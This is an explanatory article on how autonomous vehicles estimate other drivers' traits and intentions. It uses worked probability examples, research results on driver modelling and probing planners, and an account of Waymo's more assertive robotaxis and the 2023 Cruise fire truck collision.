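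Repeated observations of the same driver help a car infer that driver's traits. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 percent of drivers are habitually aggressive and merge late 60 percent of the time. Everyone else merges late 10 percent of the time, out of haste or inattention. After one late merge, the probability that the driver is aggressive is 0.10 × 0.60 / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.10), or 40 percent. If the same driver merges late on three separate days, the probability rises to 96 percent. Three late merges on one trip would be weaker evidence, because a driver who is in a hurry at the first merge is probably still in a hurry at the third. In a town where everyone merges late 60 percent of the time, the probability stays at 10 percent however many late merges the car observes.

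DeCastro and colleagues trained a network that pools several recordings of each driver. They designed it for driver-assistance systems, which can observe one person for months, whereas a robotaxi encounters most drivers once, for a few seconds.

### Traits, intentions and passing states

*A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms* (Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2020) sorts 200 driver models by what they estimate, including drivers' intentions and traits. An intention is what a driver means to do next, such as change lanes. Traits are the skills, preferences and style that shape how the driver does it. The review also counts fatigue and distraction as traits, but these can disappear within minutes or seconds, so "passing states" is a clearer term for them.

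The difference affects how long a car should remember what it has observed. Brown and colleagues explain that a method that keeps a running estimate of a driver can use evidence from far back, but may be slow to discard it when the driver's behaviour suddenly changes. A method that uses only the last few seconds adapts quickly but can overreact to noise. A long memory is better for estimating aggressiveness, and a short one for detecting distraction, since a distracted driver may look up at any moment.

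A single movement can also fit several combinations of intention and trait. *BoT-Drive* (Jin, Zeng et al., 2024) gives the example of a vehicle that slowly drifts towards the edge of its lane. The driver may be about to change lanes, making room for someone else or just erratic. The paper's planner estimates the driving style that best fits each possible intention, then compares how well the intentions explain the movement. It treats both intention and style as fixed, so it cannot represent a driver who becomes distracted halfway through.

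Labelling the recordings may not solve the problem. *StyleDrive* (2025), a benchmark for driving software, labels driving as aggressive, normal or conservative. But *Composable Driving Style for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that in slow or nearly stationary clips, such labels reflect the scene more than the driver.

### From behaviour back to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning needs no trait labels. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers choose a reward and the software searches for behaviour that earns it. The inverse method starts with recorded behaviour and searches for a reward that would explain it. Engineers list features that drivers may care about, such as speed, comfort and distance from other cars, and the software adjusts their weights until the recorded trajectories become likely:

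reward = w₁ × feature₁ + w₂ × feature₂ + …

P(trajectory) ∝ e^(reward)

The exponential allows for imperfect drivers. The trajectory with the highest reward is the most probable, but slightly worse ones are nearly as likely.

Drivers also differ in how much they care about other people's rewards. Psychologists describe this by social value orientation, an angle φ that weighs a person's own reward against someone else's:

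utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other's reward

At 0° a driver is egoistic and considers only their own reward. At 45° the driver is prosocial and weighs their own and the other person's rewards equally, and at 90° the driver is altruistic and considers only the other person's. At −45° the driver is competitive and gains from the other person's loss.

Suppose that slowing down to let someone merge lowers a driver's reward by 1 and raises the merging driver's by 3, while holding speed changes neither. For an egoistic driver, yielding has a utility of −1 and, under the exponential rule, a probability of 27 percent. For a prosocial driver, the utility is 0.71 × (−1 + 3) = 1.4 and the probability is 80 percent. If the two types are equally common, a driver who yields has a 75 percent probability of being prosocial.

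But this inference depends on assuming the right rewards. If the driver had to slow down for traffic ahead anyway, yielding might be worth +0.2 to them instead of −1. An egoistic driver would then yield 55 percent of the time, and seeing the driver yield would raise the probability that they are prosocial only to 62 percent. Software that missed the traffic ahead would overestimate that probability.

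### An angle that changes during a merge

According to MIT CSAIL's *Predicting people's driving personalities*, self-driving cars in 2019 generally assumed that all humans act the same way, which made them too cautious at intersections. In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019) tried to improve predictions by estimating each driver's Social Value Orientation, an angle that represents how selfish or altruistic the driver is.

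They learned the reward weights from recorded traffic on US Highway 101 and treated each merge as a game in which every driver chooses the best path given what the others do. For each candidate angle, the model predicted a path. The most likely angle was the one whose predicted path came closest to the real one. The researchers tested four versions on 92 merges:

| Model | Squared position error (baseline = 1) |
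|---|---|
| Baseline: other vehicles are obstacles that keep their lane | 1.000 |
| Game with egoistic drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed angle for each merge | 0.821 |
| Game with an angle updated throughout the merge | 0.753 |

The last version reduced the squared error by 25 percent, or about 13 percent in terms of distance, since the square root of 0.753 is 0.87. Most of the improvement came from allowing for different angles, and only 5 percentage points came from the game itself.

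The angle probably didn't measure a lasting trait, however. In one merge that Schwarting and colleagues describe, the driver in the target lane first appeared egoistic and left too little room. Three seconds later the driver dropped back and appeared prosocial, then closed the gap after the merge and appeared egoistic again. A lasting trait wouldn't change twice in a few seconds. The fixed angle also did worse than the updated one, even though the researchers had picked the best fixed value for each merge.

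Merging drivers were more competitive on average than the drivers around them. Most people sometimes merge and sometimes make room for others, so this difference may come from the situation. The angle therefore seems useful for predicting the next few seconds, but it may be of little use for predicting how the same driver will behave at the next junction.

A simulation also showed that the angle could be estimated accurately only while the two cars were affecting each other. The other driver's true angle was 80°. The estimate was inaccurate until the cars came close enough to interact, then quickly approached 80°, and drifted away again after the merge.

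Later researchers also used the angle to set the self-driving car's own behaviour. *RACE-SM* (2024) included it in the reward for a car merging from a ramp. *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) argued that human preferences are too varied and unclear to rely on, so engineers should make autonomous cars responsible for guiding traffic towards cooperation. A car designed to cooperate helps other drivers, but it still has to find out whether they will let it in.

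### Compressing a driver into two numbers

Inverse reinforcement learning requires engineers to decide in advance what drivers might care about. *Learning to Navigate Intersections with Unsupervised Driver Trait Inference* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that does not. An encoder compresses a vehicle's past trajectory into two numbers, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct the trajectory from them. The decoder receives the same two numbers at every time step, so training favours numbers that describe something constant about the vehicle. Liu and colleagues chose not to use trait labels because people and cultures differ in what they consider aggressive.

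Liu and colleagues trained and tested the network on about 696,000 simulated trajectories. Conservative drivers wanted to travel at 2.4 metres per second and left gaps of 0.5 to 0.7 metres, while aggressive drivers wanted to travel at 3 metres per second and left gaps of 0.3 to 0.5 metres. A simple classifier that received only the two numbers identified the driver's type correctly 98 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for an earlier method that learned to predict a driver's next action from the current state. Liu and colleagues explain that the earlier method mainly captured short-term features such as acceleration.

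They then used the two numbers to guide a car turning at a T-junction, which had to pull out in front of a driver who would yield. Aggressive drivers never yielded and would hit the car. In 500 test cases for each mix of drivers, the car's success rate averaged only 2 percentage points below that of a car that knew every driver's true type.

Another design did much worse, although its classifier was 96 percent accurate. Its driving policy had trained with true labels, so it had not learned to handle wrong ones. This is a practical reason to train a planner on the imperfect estimates it will receive on the road.

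The 98 percent figure comes from an easy test with only two types of simulated driver. Speed, gap and willingness to yield always went together, so estimating a driver's speed could largely identify the type. The two numbers also captured traffic conditions as well as driver traits. Trajectories in which the vehicle ahead had left the scene formed their own regions at the edges of the two groups. On a real road, such a network could just as easily encode a steep hill or a heavy load. Liu and colleagues named tests on real driving as a next step.

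### How people react to sudden danger

Learning from recordings is especially difficult for emergencies, because datasets contain so few of them. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, built a model from theories of perception and decision-making instead. Four of the paper's seven authors worked at Waymo. The model extends the simulated driver who moved left to see past a parked bus, and works in four steps:

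1. The driver estimates another vehicle's distance and speed from its apparent size and how fast that size grows. Very slow growth goes unnoticed.
2. The driver imagines several paths for the vehicle, favouring those that follow traffic rules. If the vehicle breaks a rule, the driver starts to consider other violations too.
3. The driver keeps to the current plan while surprise builds up, meaning evidence that the plan will turn out badly.
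4. Once the surprise passes a threshold, the driver compares a limited number of new plans and picks the best.

In one simulation, the car ahead braked suddenly while both cars were travelling at 15 metres per second. The simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to notice, another 0.6 to decide and 0.2 to move a foot to the brake. The driver's car covered 21 metres in that time. Over 896 simulations, the model's braking times varied with the gap to the car ahead much as real drivers' do.

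A harder test used a driving simulator at the University of Leeds, where an oncoming vehicle steered into the participant's lane. When the vehicle cut across at a steep angle, most people steered towards the opposite lane. When it came only partly into their lane, they steered towards the shoulder. When it headed straight for them, most people crashed, and the model crashed in 82 percent of runs.

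Schumann and colleagues attribute many of these crashes to uncertainty about the other driver. The model at first predicted that the vehicle would return to its own lane, and a safe way out often became clear too late. When the model compared ten times as many plans, collisions fell to 52 percent, so its limited planning capacity also contributed.

The researchers adjusted the model's settings by hand to fit the first two situations, then kept the same settings for a third, in which a vehicle turned into the participant's path at an intersection. They report that the model again closely reproduced people's reactions. This is better evidence than the first two fits, because a model with enough adjustable settings can match almost any data its designers have already seen.

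With one set of values, though, the model describes a typical driver. When the oncoming vehicle came only partly into the lane, the model usually steered at least half a second later than people did. Schumann and colleagues suspect that individual preferences for braking or swerving explain some of the differences in timing, and suggest varying the model's preferences to test this. To predict a particular driver's reaction, a car would still need to estimate that driver's preferences.

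Such models can serve as a benchmark for self-driving cars or play the other drivers in simulated tests. In June 2026, Waymo presented ReD, a virtual human driver it built to help its robotaxis avoid accidents (Dent, 2026, *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis*).

### When each driver is judging the other

Other drivers also try to predict what a self-driving car will do. *How Shall I Drive?* (Ren, Elliott and colleagues, 2019) describes a Waymo car that got stuck at an intersection because drivers on the other road never came to a full stop. The car interpreted this as wanting to go first, but they may have kept rolling because the car seemed about to wait. Ren and colleagues argue that a car can interpret another driver correctly only if it also estimates what that driver expects the car to do.

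In June 2026, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pride and Prejudice*, tested a detailed version of this idea on lane changes. In their model, the driver in the target lane treats the lane changer's movements as evidence of how determined they are to move over. The lane changer knows this and chooses a path partly for the message it sends. The model measures three flows of information:

- "pride" is how much the lane changer's movement reveals about their determination;
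- "prejudice" is how much the other driver's movement corrects the lane changer's belief about them;
- "inquiry" is how much the lane changer expects to learn from the other driver's reaction.

Inquiry is a mutual information, like the measure of disagreement in an ensemble. Suppose the other driver is equally likely to be obliging or stubborn. If the lane changer drifts towards the line, an obliging driver slows down 90 percent of the time and a stubborn one 10 percent. Seeing the reaction gives the lane changer an average of 0.53 bits of information about the driver's type. If the lane changer stays in the middle of the lane, neither type has a reason to react, and the lane changer learns nothing.

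Li and colleagues selected 42 lane changes from recorded highway traffic and used inverse reinforcement learning to estimate how much each driver valued sending and gathering information. They analysed 24 lane changes that drivers had to make and 16 that were optional. The table gives the average error in the predicted position after three seconds, on test scenes:

| Model | Required lane changes | Optional lane changes |
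|---|---|---|
| No communication | 1.72 m | 1.15 m |
| Full model | 1.46 m | 1.07 m |
| Full model without pride | 1.59 m | 1.06 m |
| Full model without inquiry | 1.57 m | 1.12 m |

Communication reduced the error by 15 percent for required lane changes and 7 percent for optional ones. Li and colleagues conclude that inquiry matters more than pride, but the test errors support this only for optional lane changes, where removing pride did not increase the error. For required ones, the two were about equally important. Drivers also differed more in how much they valued inquiry than in how much they valued pride. On average they placed a negative value on pride, which suggests that people tend to avoid signalling clearly when they change lanes.

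These results may not carry over fully to new drivers. The researchers fitted the model to each driver separately, using 35 three-second scenes for training and 15 for testing. All 50 scenes came from an interaction of about 15 seconds, so they must overlap heavily, and the test scenes probably share much of their data with the training scenes.

The recordings also can't confirm the motives that the model attributes to drivers. In one case, a driver slowed down before changing lanes. The full model predicted this, and its position error was up to 6 metres smaller than that of the model without communication. In the full model, the driver slowed down to test the other driver's reaction, but the real driver may have just wanted more time.

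Li and colleagues therefore had ten drivers, paired on two linked simulators, rate how clearly they had expressed their intentions and how well they had understood the other driver. The ratings rose with the model's measures of pride and prejudice, at least while pride was low, but neither correlation was significant at the usual 5 percent level (p = 0.07 and 0.08). A further analysis of the pride ratings did reach that level. Drivers who seemed to show more road rage expressed themselves less clearly. All the drivers in the recordings and the simulators were human, so the study doesn't show whether people read a robotaxi the same way.

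### Copying an average driver

Engineers can also train a network to copy recorded driving without modelling drivers' traits or motives. Schwarting and colleagues describe such a policy as "the expectation of human behavior", and an expectation is an average. Suppose half of all drivers leave a gap of 1 second and half leave 2 seconds. A network that minimises squared error and has no information about the driver will predict 1.5 seconds, even though no driver leaves that gap.

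A network that predicts several trajectories with probabilities can represent both gaps. But if a simulation uses it to draw a driving style independently at each of five decisions, only one simulated driver in 16 will behave consistently. The network can do better if it receives earlier movements that reveal the driver's style.

*PLAN-S* (2026) points out that the well-known planners DiffusionDrive and VADv2 learn typical trajectories from the pooled driving of many people, with no separate input for style. *StyleDrive* added a style label as an input to several planners, which improved their match with human driving, though the scoring favours this change because it measures how well a planner matches the labelled style. *Composable Driving Style* replaces the labels with a continuous setting that engineers can adjust without retraining. Both methods work for the ego vehicle, whose style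 engineers can choose, but the car still has to estimate the style of other drivers.

A model trained by imitation also learns little about extreme drivers. If one driver in 1,000 never lets anyone in, 20,000 recorded merges will include only about 20 such drivers. Many of them may not look unusual in the recordings, because nobody tried to merge in front of them. A model can treat all 20 as ordinary and lose almost no average accuracy. A fleet that merges 10,000 times a day would then misjudge about 10 drivers a day.

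Common bad habits cause the opposite problem, because the training data contains many examples of them. If most drivers in the recordings roll through stop signs, the network will learn to do the same unless engineers remove those examples or penalise the behaviour.

### Robotaxis that stop holding back

In late 2025, people in San Francisco noticed that Waymo's cars were driving less cautiously. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes a pedestrian who was crossing in front of one. The car started to accelerate as soon as he had passed its front end, and he concluded that Waymo had made its software more aggressive. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told the newspaper that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive".

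electrive's *El estilo de conducción de Waymo da un giro* (2025) lists other examples from the newspaper's report, including illegal U-turns and "California stops", in which a car slows down at a stop sign without stopping completely. WRVO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) adds abrupt lane changes. Waymo says that its cars still follow traffic laws but should use "common sense", according to EVMagz's *Waymo Robotaxis Shift to More Assertive Driving Style Confirmed by Alphabet Unit*. None of these reports explains whether the rolling stops came from imitating human drivers, from a deliberate setting or from an error.

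Ludwick defends the change by arguing that passive cars disrupt traffic and that Waymo needed more assertive ones to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. Hesitation can also be dangerous. Schwarting and colleagues cited an analysis of California crashes involving autonomous vehicles. In 57 percent of them, a human driver had rear-ended the autonomous vehicle, often because it did something the driver hadn't expected. Li and colleagues add that people may exploit a car that always gives way. If so, a car that sometimes insists on its right of way could make traffic more predictable.

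Critics object that the cars were safe largely because they were cautious. Wilkins argues in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxi to Drive More Aggressively* that human-like driving undermines the main case for replacing human drivers. In *Robotaxi hooligans*, Sellers expects insurers to watch closely as the cars push into gaps and accelerate harder from traffic lights. Pedestrians and cyclists who relied on the old behaviour may also misjudge the new one. Because a software update can change every car in a fleet within days, people's experience of robotaxis can become outdated much faster than their experience of human drivers.

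The crash figures don't settle the dispute, because none of them separates the miles driven before the change from those driven after it. eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* also reports 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections, and Waymo's later figure for serious crashes is no worse. The freeway ban and recall of November 2026 aren't clear evidence against assertive driving either. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* attributes the recall to problems with closed lanes and intersections where people direct traffic by hand.

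A company can make its cars more assertive by improving their predictions or by lowering how sure they must be before acting. If a car pulls out only when it is at least 95 percent sure that the other driver will yield, and it estimates 90 percent for every driver, it always waits. Better predictions might let it separate drivers who yield 99 percent of the time from those who yield 60 percent of the time. It could then pull out in front of the first group, about 77 percent of drivers, and be wrong about 1 in 100 of them. If engineers instead keep the original predictions and lower the threshold to 85 percent, the car always pulls out and is wrong about 1 driver in 10. Either change makes the car look more confident to a pedestrian or a driver behind, and Waymo hasn't said publicly how much of its cars' increased assertiveness came from each.

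## When the three kinds of ignorance combine: a hidden fire truck and a simulation

On the evening of 17 August 2023, a San Francisco fire truck on its way to an emergency hit the side of a driverless car at the corner of Turk and Polk Streets. The car belonged to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. A woman in the back seat bumped her head, according to CBS News' *Driverless robotaxi crashes with fire truck in San Francisco; Passenger injured*. An ambulance took her to hospital.

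Buildings hid the truck until it was close, and its driver was using the oncoming lane to get past a red light, so the Cruise car had very little time to work out where the truck was going. If the car's software had also been trained on too few encounters like this one, all three kinds of ignorance were present. Cruise publicly described the first two problems but didn't mention training data.

### What Cruise, the firefighters and the regulators said

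Cruise gave its version the next day in *Further update on emergency vehicle collision* (2023). Buildings at this intersection hide cross traffic until it is very near. The car identified the siren as soon as it stood out from the background noise, and the truck almost immediately once it came into view. Predicting the truck's path was harder because the truck was in the oncoming lane. The car recognised the danger and braked, but couldn't avoid the collision. Cruise also said its car had entered the intersection on a green light.

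One firefighter at the scene said the car did not yield, and another told police "It looked like it lurched", according to ABC7 News' *Driverless Cruise car struck by SF firetruck, injuring passenger, company says* (2023). These statements don't necessarily contradict Cruise's account, since a car that brakes too late also fails to yield. From the cab of a truck, hard braking might look like a lurch, but so might sudden acceleration.

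The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said only that the matter was under investigation. Earlier that month, she had complained that it wasn't firefighters' job to "babysit their vehicles" (Hetzner, 2023, *GM’s Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis off San Francisco’s*).

San Francisco's transport and planning agencies went further in a filing of 11 September with the state's utilities commission, writing that the car had failed to yield when California law required it to (San Francisco, 2023). The agencies were asking the commission to reconsider its decision to let Cruise expand, so they had an interest in faulting the car, as Cruise had in stressing how difficult the intersection was.

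Police confirmed that the truck had its lights and siren on, according to KTVU's *Cruise will comply with DMV request to cut fleet in half*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it was investigating "recent concerning incidents" and asked Cruise to halve its fleet. Cruise agreed to run at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, according to KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*. The DMV did not assign fault in its statement. According to ABC7 News, other traffic must yield to an emergency vehicle with its lights and siren on, even at a green light, and the fire department must make sure the intersection is clear.

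The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits that October, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in a different collision. General Motors gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024.

### Why the oncoming lane mattered

The truck's lane seems to have made the truck harder for the car to see, as well as making its path harder to predict. ABC7 News reported that the truck was apparently heading south in the northbound lane. Photos showed damage to the right side of the car, according to Fox Business' *Cruise robotaxi crashes into firetruck in San Francisco*. If a southbound truck hit the car's right side, the car must have been heading west, so it would have reached the northbound half of Polk Street first. A truck in that half would have been closer to the buildings on the corner.

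Cruise's account gives no speeds or times, but an invented example shows how much the lane can matter. The car and the truck both travel at 10 metres per second (22 mph) and will reach the same spot at the same time. The corner of a building stands 8 metres to the right of the car's path. The corner is 4 metres short of the half of the road the truck is using, and 8 metres short of the half where southbound traffic belongs.

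The geometry is the same as at the blind junction described earlier, so the car is 12 metres from the truck's path when it first detects the truck. If it brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, it needs exactly 12 metres to stop. It can avoid the collision only by braking immediately, with no time to work out whether the truck will stop, slow down or move back into its own lane. If the truck had been on the correct side, the car would have detected it from 16 metres away and had 0.4 seconds to spare.

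A siren can give a car more time to react because sound travels around corners. Waymo (2017) noted that drivers often hear an emergency vehicle before they see it. It was teaching its software to estimate the direction of a siren, so that its cars could pull over for a vehicle behind them and yield to one ahead. Cruise's car detected the siren, but Cruise didn't say how long before the collision, or whether the car slowed down before it detected the truck itself. A car travelling at 10 metres per second that detects a siren three seconds before a collision has 30 metres in which to react.

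Two months later, according to Cruise's *Improving emergency vehicle and first responder interactions* (2023), the company's cars began slowing to 70 percent of the speed limit at an early sign of a siren, even if they couldn't see the emergency vehicle. If the limit in the example is 10 metres per second, the car approaches at 7. It then sees the truck from 9.6 metres away and needs 6.3 metres to stop, which leaves almost half a second to judge the truck's path. The car gains this time without having to know which lane the truck will use.

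Cruise didn't mention the August collision when it announced the change, but Government Fleet's *California DMV Removes Cruise's Driverless Vehicle Testing Permits* (2023) reported that the change followed two incidents with emergency vehicles.

### Did the software lack examples?

By Cruise's count, its cars encountered emergency vehicles more than 168,000 times between January and July 2023. Cruise didn't define what it counted as an encounter, and many may have been as simple as an ambulance passing in the other direction. If one in 10,000 involved a fire truck coming out from behind a building on the wrong side of the road, the total would include only about 17 such cases.

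The manoeuvre doesn't seem to be rare in San Francisco. On the afternoon after the collision, ABC7 News filmed another fire truck at the same intersection moving to the wrong side of the road to pass stopped cars. A Cruise car there stopped only after the truck had gone by. As with the two Waymo cars that hit the same towed pickup, the repetition suggests a shared weakness in the software but doesn't show what it is.

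Robotaxis also had trouble with emergency vehicles when no building was reported to block the view. The San Francisco Fire Department's *Unusual Occurrence* reports describe a Cruise car that drove past a stop sign towards an oncoming fire engine in June 2022 and stopped in the middle of the intersection. In March 2023, a Waymo car turned left in front of a fire officer's vehicle, which had its lights and siren on, and blocked it for about a minute. A blocked view may explain why the Cruise car had so little time in August, but it may not fully explain the collision.

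The October update included better predictions of whether a fire truck would drive through a red light, and how fast. Cruise was also working to detect a wider variety of sirens more quickly. These changes suggest that its software had been weak in both areas. A lack of training data is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation, because engineers can improve a prediction with new recordings, a new rule or a different model, and Cruise didn't say which it used.

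The car also needed to predict the truck driver's short-term intention rather than a trait. The driver was responding to an emergency, and a patient person and an aggressive one might both have driven through the red light. Intentions and traits pose the same timing problem, though, because the car has to infer either one from a few moments of movement.

### How one gap widens another

Consider a car that has to decide whether an approaching driver is aggressive or considerate. It starts with even odds and checks every half second whether the driver is holding their speed. Suppose that an aggressive driver is 1.5 times as likely as a considerate one to do so. Each time the car sees it, the odds of "aggressive" are multiplied by 1.5:

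odds after n observations = 1.5ⁿ

probability = odds / (1 + odds)

Six observations raise the odds to 11.4 and the probability to 92 percent. If a building hides the driver for the first half of that time, the car gets only three observations and the probability reaches only 77 percent. The car also gets fewer observations of faster drivers. A driver at 10 metres per second takes three seconds to cover 30 metres of visible road, enough for six observations, while one at 15 metres per second takes two seconds, enough for only four.

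The factor of 1.5 must be estimated from data. If engineers have 20 recordings of each type of driver, and 12 aggressive drivers and 8 considerate ones held their speed, the estimated rates are 60 and 40 percent, which gives 1.5. But the true rates could easily be 50 and 42 percent, which gives about 1.2. Even if aggressive drivers hold their speed only half the time, 12 or more of 20 will do so in about a quarter of such samples.

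| Observations | Car's estimate, using 1.5 | Justified estimate, if the true factor is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 77% | 63% |
| 6 | 92% | 75% |

Observing the driver for longer does not correct this mistake. After three observations, the car estimates a 23 percent chance that the driver is considerate, when the evidence supports 37 percent. After six, it estimates 8 percent, when the evidence supports 25 percent. The car has become more confident that the driver is not considerate, but its estimate of the chance that it is wrong has fallen from about two thirds of the correct figure to about one third.

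A car that overestimates another driver's aggressiveness mostly just waits unnecessarily for someone who would have let it in. Underestimating aggressiveness is dangerous, and this can happen when the evidence suggests that the driver will yield. The car may then put the chance of a refusal at 8 percent and pull out when the real chance is 25 percent.

Occlusion can also distort the training data. As Papais and colleagues noted, standard training labels leave out hidden road users, and similar omissions could bias a model's starting estimate. Suppose 1,000 drivers come around a blind corner and 200 of them are aggressive. If the training software discards any vehicle that was visible for less than two seconds, it may lose half of the aggressive drivers, because they are fast, and none of the others. The remaining data contains 100 aggressive drivers out of 900, so the model learns that 11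 percent of drivers are aggressive, when the true share is 20 percent.

Driving past the corner more often doesn't help, because the same software discards data on the same kind of driver every time. Young called this kind of gap mechanism-reducible, meaning that only a different source of data can close it. A drone or a roadside camera could record the whole approach. Engineers can also reconstruct some of the missing movement afterwards, as Papais and colleagues did.

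Recordings of fire trucks could have a similar gap. At a corner like Turk and Polk, a car's recording of a truck would start when the truck came into view, already in the oncoming lane. It wouldn't show the queue at the red light or the truck pulling out to pass it. A model trained on such recordings could learn that trucks sometimes appear on the wrong side of the road, but not which situations lead them there.

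The three problems can bias an estimate in the same direction. In the next table, 20 percent of drivers are aggressive, the true factor is 1.5, and a fully informed car gets six observations. The other rows show what the car would estimate for the same driver if some of this information were missing.

| What goes wrong | Estimated probability that the driver is aggressive |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74% |
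| The car gets only three observations | 46% |
| The data omits half of the aggressive drivers | 59% |
| Scarce data gives a factor of 1.2 instead of 1.5 | 43% |
| All three | 18% |

The car would still consider the driver fairly likely to be aggressive with any one of these problems alone, but with all three it would think the driver slightly less likely to be aggressive than the average driver really is. Errors can also cancel out, for example if the starting estimate is too low and the factor is too high, but engineers can't count on that.

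Missing observations can also make a car's warning signs less reliable. In tests by Distelzweig and colleagues, ensemble disagreement was a poorer guide to prediction errors when half of every vehicle's history was missing. A partly blocked view may therefore make predictions worse and also make it harder for the car to detect that they are worse.

### Moving to provoke a reaction

A car with little time can try to get more information from each observation. Edging forward at a blind corner lets it see more of the road. It can also edge forward when the other vehicle is already in view, to find out how the other driver reacts. Researchers call this probing.

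An aggressive driver and a considerate one may behave almost identically while they are still far from the car. If each observation multiplies the odds that a driver is aggressive by only 1.1, three observations raise the probability from 50 to 57 percent. If the car moves slightly towards the other driver's lane, considerate drivers tend to ease off and aggressive ones tend to hold their speed. Each observation might then multiply the odds by 2, and three would raise the probability from 50 to 89 percent.

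The other driver also has to interpret the car's movement. On 20 August 2023, three days after the Cruise collision, San Francisco's Truck 12 was responding to an alarm with lights and siren on when a Waymo car began to cross in front of it. The car stopped and started three times. The truck's driver swerved into the oncoming lane to avoid it, according to the San Francisco Fire Department. A car that edges forward to test another driver's reaction could look much the same to that driver, although nothing in the report suggests that the Waymo car was doing this.

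Waiting for certainty can also be risky. Understanding AI's *Do driverless cars have a first responder problem?* reported that Cruise and Waymo cars stopped and requested instructions when their software couldn't interpret a situation. This was usually harmless, but at fires and crashes, the cars sometimes sat for minutes where emergency crews needed to work. A planner needs a way to decide when more information is worth the disruption of getting it.

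### One measure of confidence

In *When to Probe and When to Act*, Wang, Chakravarty and Lyu (2026) propose a planner that uses a single measure of confidence to control both probing and the safety margin. They argue that earlier planners treated these separately. A fixed margin can be too small when the planner has little information about the other driver and too large when it has a lot.

The planner represents the other driver's character by one number, which runs from cooperative to aggressive. Its belief about this number is a bell curve with a mean and a variance. Each new observation can narrow the curve, through a method called a Kalman filter. Where the particle filter in the earlier lane-change experiments kept a thousand guesses about each driver, the Kalman filter needs only the centre and width of the curve. Wang and colleagues then define clarity:

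clarity = 1 / (1 + variance)

Clarity approaches 1 as the car becomes certain and 0 as its belief becomes very vague. It affects the plan in two ways:

penalty for ignorance = weight × (1 − clarity)

required margin = basic margin + κ × (1/clarity − 1)

The penalty makes the planner favour movements that will reveal something about the driver. The constant κ sets how much extra room the car must leave when it is unsure. Since 1/clarity − 1 equals the variance, the extra room grows in proportion to the variance. With an invented κ of 0.5 metres, the formulas give these values:

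| Standard deviation of the belief | Clarity | Penalty, as a share of its maximum | Extra margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.20 | 80% | 2.0 m |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.5 m |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 8% | 0.05 m |

The car gradually stops probing without needing a separate rule. Precision, which is 1 divided by the variance, measures how much the car has learned. Clarity rises by 0.17 when precision goes from 1 to 2, but by only 0.03 when it goes from 4 to 5. A second probe that is as informative as the first therefore adds less clarity, and eventually another probe is not worth the lost time.

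The planner applies the margin to the worst predicted outcomes rather than the average one. It calculates the conditional value at risk (CVaR), here the average gap between the vehicles in the worst 5 percent of predicted outcomes. If the predicted gap is 4 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre, the CVaR is 4 − 2.06, or about 1.9 metres. With a basic margin of 1 metre, a car with a clarity of 0.2 needs 3 metres, so it has to slow down or look for another plan. A car with a clarity of 0.92 needs 1.05 metres and can go ahead.

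The margin works as a penalty rather than an absolute limit, so the planner can violate it if every alternative carries a higher penalty. The margin is therefore not a guarantee like the one Nyberg and colleagues proved for their planner.

Wang and colleagues describe one simulated crossing at an intersection without traffic lights:

1. At the start, the car considers cooperative, neutral and aggressive drivers about equally likely. Clarity is low, so the required margin is large.
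2. After 1.3 seconds, the car has edged forward cautiously, and its belief has shifted towards an aggressive driver.
3. After 2.6 seconds, the evidence for an aggressive driver is stronger. Clarity has risen, so the extra margin shrinks and the car has less reason to keep probing.
4. After 3.9 seconds, the belief is narrower still and the car is making its way across.
5. After 5.5 seconds, the car has cleared the intersection.

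The extra margin shrank even though the other driver turned out to be aggressive. Clarity measures only how certain the car is about the driver, while the predicted gap separately accounts for the driver's expected behaviour. The car can therefore leave less extra margin for a driver it has confidently identified as aggressive than for one whose traits are still uncertain.

Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how much performance the planner gives up in order to learn, and this limit shrinks as clarity rises. They also prove a limit on how much worse the planner can do than one that knows the driver's true character. The second proof assumes that the car's confidence is justified. Specifically, the car's variance must be calibrated, meaning that it is at least as large as the average squared error of its estimate.

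This assumption can fail when data are scarce. Suppose the car's belief starts with a variance of 1, and it gets eight observations. If its model uses a noise variance of 1 for each, the calculated remaining variance is 0.11 and the clarity is 0.9. If real drivers vary more from moment to moment and the noise variance is actually 4, even the best use of the observations leaves a variance of 0.33 and a clarity of 0.75. The car then adds at most a third of the extra margin it should.

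Because clarity controls both safeguards, the same error would also make the car stop probing too early. Wang and colleagues linked the safeguards so that a car could not be poorly informed and overconfident about its margin at the same time. That protection depends on an accurate model of human behaviour, because an inaccurate one weakens both safeguards.

### Five thousand runs and a close second

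Wang and colleagues first compared their planner with four others, which they had rebuilt for the same simulation. Each planner attempted 500 lane merges and 500 intersection crossings. Their planner succeeded most often, in 94.6 percent of merges and 93.2 percent of crossings, and had the lowest collision rates, 1.2 and 1.4 percent.

The closest competitor was D-MPPI, a 2024 method that also accounts for how the car's actions help it learn about other drivers. D-MPPI collided 7 times in 500 merges and 8 times in 500 intersection crossings, compared with 6 and 7 times for the new planner, so the two were about equally safe in this test. The new planner succeeded in 939 of its 1,000 runs and D-MPPI in 921, a difference that could also be due to chance. D-MPPI was faster by about half a second in merges and one second at intersections. D-MPPI also used the settings from its original paper,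 while the researchers tuned the other three competitors for this test.

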